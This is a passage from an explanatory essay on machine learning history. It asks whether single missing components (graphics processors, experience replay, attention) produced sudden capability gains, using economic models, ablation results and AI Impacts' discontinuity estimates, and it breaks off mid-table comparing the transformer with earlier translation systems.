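# Missing Components and Sudden Capability Gains in the History of Machine Learning

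## What does it mean for one missing component to hold back a whole system?

In machine learning, programs gain abilities from examples or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. Several times, a machine learning system had most of what it needed but performed poorly until one more part was added. The usual examples are graphics processors, which are video game chips that also suit the arithmetic of machine learning; attention, which lets a language model relate each word to the words around it; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer; and long context, which lets a model take in a great deal of text at once. Researchers can partly settle by measurement whether one part made the difference in these cases and how sudden the gain was. The answers also matter for safety, because a dangerous ability that lacks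 only one part could appear with little warning.

Game-playing programs provide a smaller case. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing a million games against itself, until it played about as well as the best humans. Many researchers then spent 20 years trying to repeat the success in other domains. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) recounts that they often failed because their programs settled on bad strategies or the numbers inside the programs grew without limit. Much of the field retreated to simpler methods. Then DeepMind built an agent that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and the approach suddenly became respectable again. Parr judges that surprisingly little had changed between the two programs.

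Both used a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input (a screen image, a sentence) into an output (a move, the next word). The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the network on data, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score. Language models train in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is all later training, including RLHF. It accounts for a growing share of improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.

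A component is any part that an AI system needs. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of recent progress. All three are components, and so is a training method or a kind of memory. A missing component is one whose absence keeps the whole system's performance low even though the other parts are good enough. This definition excludes systems that lack several components at once.

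### Adding and multiplying

How much a weak component lowers a system's performance depends on how the components combine. A system might have three components with quality rated from 0 to 1, two good ones at 0.9 and a poor one at 0.1. In an additive model, performance is the average of the three qualities, so each component contributes its share regardless of the others. In a multiplicative model, performance is the product of the three qualities.

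| State of the system | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.081 |
| One strong component rises to 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.090 |
| The weak component rises to 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.729 |

In the additive model, repairing the weak component gains eight times as much as perfecting a strong one, but only because the repair is an improvement eight times as large (0.8 against 0.1). In the multiplicative model, it gains 72 times as much. Components that behave like this are complements, which means they are worth much more together than the sum of their separate values.

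The multiplicative model also shows how potential can build up unnoticed. Suppose the two good components were earlier at 0.5 each. Raising both to 0.9 moves the whole system only from 0.025 to 0.081, which looks like slow progress. But it also raises the gain from repairing the weak component from 0.2 to 0.648. An overhang is this unused potential in the other parts, which becomes usable when the missing component arrives.

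One version of the idea concerns hardware. Searching for the right design of an AI system probably takes more compute than training one system, and training takes more than running it, so whoever finds the design may already own enough machines to run vast numbers of copies. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, with roughly human breadth of ability), the research group AI Impacts finds this argument weak because new software normally replaces slightly worse software that already runs on the same machines. On this view, plentiful hardware can amplify a jump in capability but cannot cause one.

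If two of the three components are poor, with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.009. Raising either poor component to 0.9 brings the product to 0.081, a gain of 0.072. Raising the other then adds 0.648. The second improvement looks nine times as important as the first, even though the two components are alike. An observer who saw only the final step would conclude that the second component was the missing one, while someone who tested it years earlier, when the other was still poor, would have rejected it.

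Economists have studied the multiplicative model closely. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because launching in the cold made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer's expected output for a process with *n* tasks is

*y* = *k*<sup>α</sup> × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

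where *k* is capital, the exponent α sets how strongly output depends on it, *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everything goes perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's full value that survives one worker's performance. Raising any one *q* is worth more the higher the product of the others, so a firm with excellent people in every post but one will pay the most for an excellent person in the last. And quantity cannot stand in for quality: two mediocre chefs do not make one good one.

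That second property is an assumption, and a shaky one for AI systems. A laboratory with a worse algorithm can often reach the same result by buying more compute. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later paper in the same line of economics, says that trouble at one point in a chain can cut output substantially *if* the inputs are complementary. When one input can substitute for another, a weak component raises costs but doesn't hold back the whole system.

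A related result in computer engineering is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a program's running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Speeding up a tenth of the program 10,000-fold therefore makes the whole only 1.11 times faster. The law also illustrates overhang. Removing a part that uses 1% of the running time makes the program about 1% faster. But if engineers first make the other 99% run a hundred times faster, the same part, unchanged, takes up about half of the remaining time, and removing it roughly doubles the speed.

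In a 1983 study of the growth of electric power, the historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging part of a technological system a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of a front line that sags backwards. Campbell's *Reverse Salients* quotes Hughes's definition of these as components that have "fallen behind or are out of phase with the others". Thomas Edison's direct-current network, for example, could supply electricity efficiently only within a couple of kilometres of a generator. Edison tried rewiring and storage batteries, which helped somewhat. Alternating current solved the problem, but it was a different system rather than a better part for the old one. Stories about missing components tend to overlook the possibility that the solution will replace much of the existing system.

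### What the Atari agent needed

We can look for this pattern in measured results from DeepMind's Atari agent, DQN (deep Q-network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. DQN takes the last four frames of the game as input and estimates how much score will follow from choosing each joystick and button position. To improve these estimates, it computes a target after each move by adding the points it has just won to its own estimate of what the next state of the game is worth. It then shifts its earlier estimate towards that target.

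This procedure is unstable in at least two ways, and the designers had a remedy for each. First, successive frames of a game look nearly alike, so a network that learns from them in order keeps overfitting to the last few seconds of play. Experience replay, already an old technique by then, stores past moments and trains the network on a random sample of them. Second, the network computes its own training targets, so every correction also changes the targets. A separate target network, a copy of the main one that stays frozen between periodic updates, holds the targets still for a while.

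Mnih and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component from a working system to see how much performance falls. The first four columns of numbers below are the game scores Parr lists, rounded. The last two are calculated from those scores and estimate what both remedies would have achieved together, first if their separate gains had added and then if they had multiplied.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Both, if gains added | Both, if gains multiplied |
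|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 248 | 803 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 944 | 4,069 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 5,518 | 8,099 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 1,550 | 2,991 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 897 | 1,020 |

In all five games, using both remedies raises the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, so they are complements to some degree, though the degree varies a lot. The multiplicative model is nearly exact in Seaquest and close in Space Invaders and River Raid. In Enduro, it predicts four times the actual score, while the additive model is only 6% off. The additive model is also closer in Breakout, but the starting score there is only 3, so rounding alone makes the multiplicative prediction rough.

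Breakout best fits the popular picture of a missing component. The agent keeps 3% of its score without replay and about three quarters without the target network. A system with everything except replay would have been nearly useless, yet one step from a good one. In Seaquest, removing either component lowers the score by roughly two thirds, and the credit each receives depends on which was added first. The target network adds 727 points if it comes first and 2,071 if it comes second, so there is no answer to which of the two had been missing.

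Ablations are also limited as evidence about history because they remove a part from the finished system while leaving everything else at its 2015 standard. They can't show that researchers in 1995 lacked only replay and a target network. Those researchers also lacked fast computers, and Parr counts the 50 million frames of training that the agent needed among its unsatisfying aspects. Researchers soon added to the Atari agent, DQN. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six later extensions because nobody knew which were complementary, and found that the combination beat earlier agents on the Atari benchmark in both final performance and data efficiency. Like the 2015 work, it used ablations to measure how the components complemented each other.

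### Three things that people call sudden

Adding a missing component produces a sudden gain only if the component matters greatly and arrives quickly. If the weak component in the three-part example improves a little every month from 0.1 to 0.9, performance climbs steadily from 0.081 to 0.729. The component need not be large or deep. In the "missing gear" argument, as described in *Missing gear for intelligence* on Issa Rice's wiki, a small last piece causes the discontinuity.

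Suppose scores on a benchmark have been rising by 5 points a year. If a new method adds 15 points at once and the old pace then resumes, that is a level jump, a one-time rise in performance well above the earlier trend. If the method instead adds nothing at first but doubles the pace to 10 points a year, that is a change of slope, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. After three years both paths reach the same score, so someone who compares only the start and the end cannot tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to react in time, because a change of slope gives warning before the full gain arrives.

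The third case is smooth progress that crosses a threshold of usefulness. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, whose range improves gradually until they can reach the next island. AI systems can cross a similar threshold on long tasks. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task without error about 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Users see an unreliable product become useful, even though no component was missing and none improved suddenly. As in Kremer's model, the success rates of the steps multiply, and here they all rise slowly together.

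Economic incentives give a reason to doubt that crossing a threshold of this kind makes value for money jump. AI Impacts imagines a world in which guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than just under. Manufacturers whose bullets travel at 100 metres per second would spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that threshold. The first gun to cross it would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would barely change, though bullet speed might well jump. The argument is theoretical, as AI Impacts concedes, and it requires that people can see the threshold coming, because nobody would spend that much to reach a threshold they hadn't noticed.

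### Two units for a jump

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. The 15-point leap above has a size of three years, but it would have a size of only a year and a half in a field where scores had been rising by 10 points a year. In computer chess, AI Impacts finds a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology. Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare different fields, but it requires a judgement about which earlier trend to extend, and it doesn't work where there was no trend. For example, the first scooter of a new make would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, so AI Impacts excludes such cases.

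The other unit is compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a method's compute-equivalent gain as *C*′/*C*. *C* is the compute used to train a model as efficiently as possible. *C*′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the method would need to match the first model's performance once the method is added. If the model without the method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

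Researchers rarely have a full series of models to compare, so they often settle for a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute. The gain on those benchmarks is therefore above 20, and the extra training used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with only about 7 times its compute, so the lower bound there is about 7. Davidson and colleagues stress that a gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a method as useful overall as 20 times the compute, because more compute tends to help with every task, while a calculator helps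 with only some.

The gain can also depend on the size of the model. Prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones. This makes it a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with compute. A single figure for the gain from such a method applies only to the scale at which it was measured.

The compute-equivalent gain also gives a rough test of how necessary a missing component was. In a pure O-ring system, no amount of compute would make up for the missing part, and *C*′ would not exist. A finite gain means that enough extra compute could have replaced the part. A component with a gain of 3 saves money, but one with a gain of many thousands was practically indispensable, because no laboratory of its day could have obtained that much extra compute.

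## Did graphics processors alone unlock deep learning?

Graphics processors supply only compute, so their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which they speed up training. This makes them the easiest of the famous components to test. If deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) lacked only fast hardware, old algorithms should have started to outperform other methods as soon as somebody ran them on graphics processors.

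The algorithms were old. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a program that read digits from US zip codes with 1% error when allowed to reject about 9% of them. It learned by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. It was also a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, so a filter that detects a pen stroke in one corner detects it everywhere. A companion paper from the same year describes a network with 9,760 parameters that took three days to train on 7,291 digits. In 2012, AlexNet, a much larger network, used the same two ideas to win an image recognition contest by about ten percentage points.

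### Why the cards are fast

Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple curve *f*. With the layer's weights in a matrix *W* and a batch of training examples as the columns of a matrix *X*, the whole layer computes

*Y* = *f*(*WX*), where entry (*i*, *j*) of *WX* is *w*<sub>*i*1</sub>*x*<sub>1*j*</sub> + *w*<sub>*i*2</sub>*x*<sub>2*j*</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*in*</sub>*x*<sub>*nj*</sub>

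Backpropagation needs two more matrix products of about the same size, one to find how each weight should change and one to pass the error to the layer below. Training is therefore mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry of a product is a separate sum that can be computed at the same time as the others.

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores, built to work through long sequences of varied instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of simple cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, each card that trained AlexNet could perform about 1.6 trillion operations a second, compared with 0.2 trillion for a four-core CPU of the time. The card could also read its memory almost ten times as fast.

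Getting that speed took work. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving data to and from the card. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent training examples across in large batches. Software was also an obstacle, because until 2007 programmers had to express their problems as a series of graphics operations. That year, the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

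### Old algorithms on new cards

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Their graphics card was 12.9 times as fast as a dual-core CPU on the smallest model and 72.6 times as fast on the largest, because large matrices keep more of the card's cores busy. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. The recent networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. For sparse coding, another learning method, the gain was only 5- to 15-fold. The experiments measured time and did not show that the bigger networks recognised anything better.

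Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, a Swiss group, ran the more telling experiment a year later. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they trained a plain network without convolution by what they called "good old" backpropagation, changing little except the network's size and the hardware. The graphics card made training 40 times faster than on a CPU. Their best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train, compared with about six months on the CPU. Its error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was 0.35%, against 0.39% and 0.40% for the best earlier methods, both more complex. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

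This is the best evidence for the hardware story, but it's weaker than it looks. The test set has 10,000 digits, and the new record beat the old one by only four. The program also rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training images before every pass through the data, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues credit these deformations with preventing so large a network from memorising its examples, and they report no run without them. Still, the deformation technique dated from 2003 and backpropagation was even older, so the main new element was the speed of the card.

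Speech recognition followed a similar course, with no leap when graphics cards first arrived. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, reports that two graduate students using Nvidia cards slightly beat the best previous result on a speech benchmark in 2009, and that a phone product had followed by 2012.

### AlexNet

The leap came in recognising objects in photographs. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, which Fei-Fei Li's group gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. The annual contest used 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per image, and the "top-5" error is the share of images for which all five were wrong. (The "top-1" error allows one guess.)

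*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network of 60 million parameters with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, a consumer graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two. Training took five to six days and 90 passes through the images. A single network reached a top-5 error of 18.2%, and the average of five networks reached 16.4%. The winning entry added two more networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and reached 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%.

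Two newer techniques made such a network trainable. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces the S-shaped curve *f* with max(0, *x*), which does not flatten out for large inputs. A small test network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast. Dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no neuron can depend on particular other neurons. It roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

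Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several other parts separately. The table shows how many percentage points each one took off the error.

| Part | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second card, which allowed a larger network | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation between neighbouring neurons | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling (summarising overlapping patches) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour changes in training images | over 1 | not reported |
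| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On the 2010 contest data, the network had 37.5% top-1 error, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. If the gains in the table add, the five refinements account for about 6 of the 8.2 points of difference. On top-5 error, the four refinements with known figures account for 4 of 8.7 points. A good part of the famous margin therefore came from small improvements, none of which anyone would call the missing component. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about 2 points.

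There is no such figure for the graphics cards, ReLU, dropout or the ImageNet data. If any one of these had been missing, Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to train a much smaller network or a badly overfitted one. The ablations therefore measure the contributions of the refinements but not those of the main candidates.

### What the cards were worth

Dive into Deep Learning puts AlexNet's training at about 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A CPU running at its peak of 0.2 trillion operations a second would need 37 days. The graphics cards used ran at a little over 40% of their peak, and a CPU at the same efficiency would need about three months. That pace would have allowed a single slow run but ruled out the many trial runs that a new design requires.

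With enough money, researchers could also have used CPUs instead of graphics cards. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, as Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery*, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, which describes that later work, treats large clusters and graphics cards as two ways to reach the same goal.

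The cards explain even less of the growth in training compute between 1989 and AlexNet. By the same method of counting, the 1989 digit reader took about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations to train, and AlexNet took ten million times as many. Replacing one CPU with two cards accounts for a factor of 16, and training also ran for about twice as long. Nearly all the rest came from two decades of ordinary progress in processors and from software that used them better.

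Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that pace, a 16-fold speed-up equals four to six years of progress, and their 40-fold speed-up equals five to eight. On this rough reckoning, graphics cards brought AlexNet forward by several years rather than making it possible. However, the speed of single CPU cores had already hit a power limit, as Raina and colleagues noted, and chip makers were adding more cores instead. The trend would continue only for programs that could run in parallel, so some kind of parallel hardware was probably unavoidable.

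### The other candidates

Labelled data has a strong claim, and AlexNet's own creators made it. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". But every team in the 2010 and 2011 contests had the same images, and none got its top-5 error below 25%. Data without a large neural network did little, and fast cards without a large labelled dataset had produced only narrow wins in digits and speech. The two together produced a leap, as one would expect of complements. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the cards, because at 0.4% error there was hardly any room left for a leap in digits.)

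Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, has given longer lists. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and poor initial weights. In a later version, which appears in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, the computers are millions of times too slow, the datasets are thousands of times too small, and the wrong choice of *f* is an additional cause. The figures differ too much between versions to be measurements. The ten-million-fold rise in compute fits the second version, but the 165-fold rise in training images between the 1989 network and AlexNet fits the first.

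At the scale of the Swiss group's networks, enough compute made up for the lack of better initial weights and a better *f*. The networks used the old S-shaped curve and small random starting weights, and one with nine hidden layers still reached 0.44% error. Bengio and colleagues say that ReLU made deep networks easy to train without first training each layer separately, a step many researchers had thought essential. Given the Swiss results, ReLU looks like a component with a finite gain, perhaps around 6, rather than an irreplaceable one.

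The last candidate, researchers' willingness to try, is not part of the system itself. By 2006 convolutional networks already beat simpler methods at recognising handwriting, faces and some objects, according to slides by LeCun (2006). In the same slides, LeCun asks whether anyone has solved the training of deep networks and answers "NO!" A leading computer vision conference later rejected a paper by his group because it used neural networks. In 2009 the main vision conference gave ImageNet only a poster, and Li's team handed out branded pens to attract interest, according to Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*. Cireşan and colleagues asked in print why there was no literature on simply training big plain networks. Part of their answer was that deep networks had seemed to work no better than shallow ones, which was a reasonable conclusion from experiments on slow machines. Scepticism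 probably delayed progress, but slow hardware was one of its causes, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Rerunning 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network to see how much later knowledge could have improved it. The original data no longer existed, so Karpathy used the same number of shrunken MNIST digits. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days. The rebuilt network misclassified 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the original paper. Karpathy then changed the methods and the amount of data but kept the network the same size.

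| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, 7,291 training digits | 4.09% |
| Modern methods, 7,291 digits | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 digits | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, 50,000 digits | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors. Four fifths of that improvement came from two remedies for overfitting: shifting the training images by up to a pixel, and dropout, which Karpathy introduced along with ReLU. ReLU by itself brought no substantial gain. The first change, a modern way of scoring errors during training, made the test result slightly worse because the network memorised its training examples perfectly.

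So researchers in 1989 could have done much better with modern methods on the computers they had, though training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. Data and methods were also partial substitutes here. Training on seven times as many digits cut the error by a third with the old methods but only by a fifth with the new ones, presumably because shifted images already provide some of the benefit of extra data.

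Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and judged that further gains would need a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer, though he didn't test this. Many later inventions help only large networks, so researchers could not have seen their value in 1989. The experiment is evidence that hardware wasn't the only thing missing, but it also suggests that hardware would soon have become the limit.

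### How big was the jump?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the same data to produce three estimates of AlexNet's advance, equal to 3, 4 or 6 years of earlier progress. The best top-5 error in the contest was 28.2% in 2010 and about 25.8% in 2011. For AlexNet, AI Impacts uses 16.4%, the result without the extra training data.

If the raw error falls by a constant amount each year, AlexNet's 9.4-point drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend. But a straight line would reach zero errors by about 2022 and then go negative. It also treats a fall from 50% to 49% as equal to a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second eliminates half of the remaining mistakes and is surely harder.

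Taking the logarithm of the error assumes that progress removes a constant *share* of the remaining mistakes each year, about 8.5% here, which makes the jump 4 years. The reciprocal, 1 divided by the error, is the number of images a program handles per mistake. It rose from 3.55 to 3.88 between 2010 and 2011, and then to 6.10 with AlexNet, a jump of about 6 years. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw error, but two data points can't show which of them had been following a straight line.

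The choice of AlexNet entry matters about as much. The next table applies the same calculation to all three results.

| AlexNet result | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 18.2% | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Five networks, 16.4% | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Seven networks with extra data, 15.3% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |

The trend is also short, so these estimates are only a rough guide. If the 2011 winner had scored 25.0% instead of 25.8%, the middle row would shrink by around 40%, to 1.7, 2.5 and 3.6 years. None of these versions comes near ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity.

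AlexNet also sped up later progress. By 2015 the best error rate was 4.5%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020), slightly better than a trained human annotator's 5.1%. The error rate had fallen by about a third each year from the winning 15.3% in 2012, roughly four times the proportional rate before AlexNet. Better hardware and deeper networks contributed, as did most of the field switching to neural networks within a year or two. For anyone watching the contest, the faster pace afterwards mattered at least as much as the initial jump.

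### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's terms, a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades and then won it by chance, because companies had developed graphics cards for video games. Specialised machines did exist in the 1980s, but most suited the logic-based programs that dominated AI at the time.

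The same thing may now be happening to other ideas. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for the transformer, today's standard design for language models, may lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion that could turn out better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and argues that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

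Hooker admits that the theory is hard to test, since nobody can easily find out how a failed idea would have done on different machines. Neural networks are a rare case where this was eventually tested. When an idea fails on today's chips, its benchmark scores will look much the same whether it needs better chips or is just a bad idea.

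## What held language models back before attention and the transformer?

In 2014 the leading neural networks for text worked through it one word at a time. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every word:

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents word *t*, and *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the hidden state after the previous word. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle a sentence of any length. With a simple *f*, however, information about an early word fades with each update, and so does the error signal that backpropagation sends back toward earlier words.

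The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, slows this fading by adding a memory cell with gates, which are small learned functions with outputs between 0 and 1. One gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another how much new information to write, and a third how much to pass on. If the first gate stays near 1, information can survive many steps. LSTMs and similar networks dominated language modelling and translation until 2017, but they had two limits that better gates could not remove.

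### One vector for a whole sentence

The first limit was clearest in translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector (a list of numbers). A second network, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector, one word at a time. The vector had a fixed length, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

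Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected this vector was a bottleneck. They trained an ordinary encoder–decoder with 1,000 units in each half, and a second model that used attention to draw on every position in the source sentence. They trained both models for about five days on the same 348 million words of English–French text. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those in a human translation.

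| System | All sentences | Sentences with known words only |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, much longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional phrase-based system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Translation quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer in models without attention, but attention prevented this drop even at 50 words or more. One test sentence, about a doctor's right to admit patients, ended with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The model without attention strayed from the original meaning halfway through and ended with the French for "depending on his state of health".

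The attention model's encoder also read each sentence in both directions, so some of the nine-point gain may have come from that. The pattern by length still fits the bottleneck explanation well. Even with attention, the models' vocabularies covered only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, and Moses stayed well ahead on sentences that contained other words.

### How attention works

Bahdanau and colleagues kept the encoder's hidden state for every source word instead of only a final summary. Before each output word, a small network scores how relevant each source position is. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the hidden states. Since the weights vary smoothly, backpropagation can train the scoring network along with everything else, without labels showing which English word corresponds to which French one.

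Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used a faster version, built from matrix products:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*)*V*

Three learned matrices turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information to pass on. The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold these vectors for all the words, and *d* is the number of entries in each query or key.

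We can compute a new vector for "barked" in the sentence "the dog barked", using invented numbers in place of the ones a real model would learn. If the query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 1), then *d* = 4 and √*d* = 2.

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| barked | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

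To get each score, multiply the query and the key number by number and add up the products. For "dog" that is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. Softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5) = (2.1, 7.9)

The new vector for "barked" consists mostly of information from "dog". The product *QK*<sup>T</sup> gives the scores for every pair of words at once.

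Dividing by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without this division, "dog" would get 0.87 in this example. The weights become more lopsided with longer vectors because the scores spread out. If the numbers in queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a score has variance *d*, so with *d* = 64 its standard deviation is 8. Two words whose scores are one standard deviation apart would then differ in weight by a factor of *e*<sup>8</sup>, about 3,000. After scaling, the factor is 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very lopsided weights stall learning because small changes to the network then barely affect the output.

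### What changed in 2017

The second limit was speed. A recurrent network must compute its hidden states in order, so it cannot compute the 50th before the 49th. The attention mechanism introduced in 2014 did not change this, because it was added to a recurrent encoder and decoder. Graphics processors are poorly suited to such sequential work because their speed comes from doing many calculations at once. Engineers could process many sentences in parallel, but memory limited how many long sentences they could process together.

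Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence. Their transformer uses self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to each other, so it can process all positions at once during training. The trained model still generates text one word at a time. Information from the first word of a 50-word sentence takes 49 updates to reach the last word in a recurrent network, but only one step in a self-attention layer.

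Self-attention also takes less computation than recurrence for sentences. A self-attention layer takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations for *n* words with vectors of length *d*, and a recurrent layer takes *nd*². With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations against 13 million. Once *n* exceeds *d*, self-attention takes more operations than recurrence, which later made long texts computationally demanding.

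Without recurrence, attention alone takes no account of word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. It also runs eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, because a single weighted average mixes different kinds of relation together. Using one head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points, removing dropout lowered it by 1.2, and cutting the six layers to two lowered it by 2.1.

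The next table compares the transformer with the best earlier single models on translation from English. GNMT is Google's 2016 recurrent system, which already used attention. ConvS2S replaces recurrence with convolution, and MoE activates only some of its parts for each word.

| Model | German, BLEU | German, training operations | French, BLEU | French, training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
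| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
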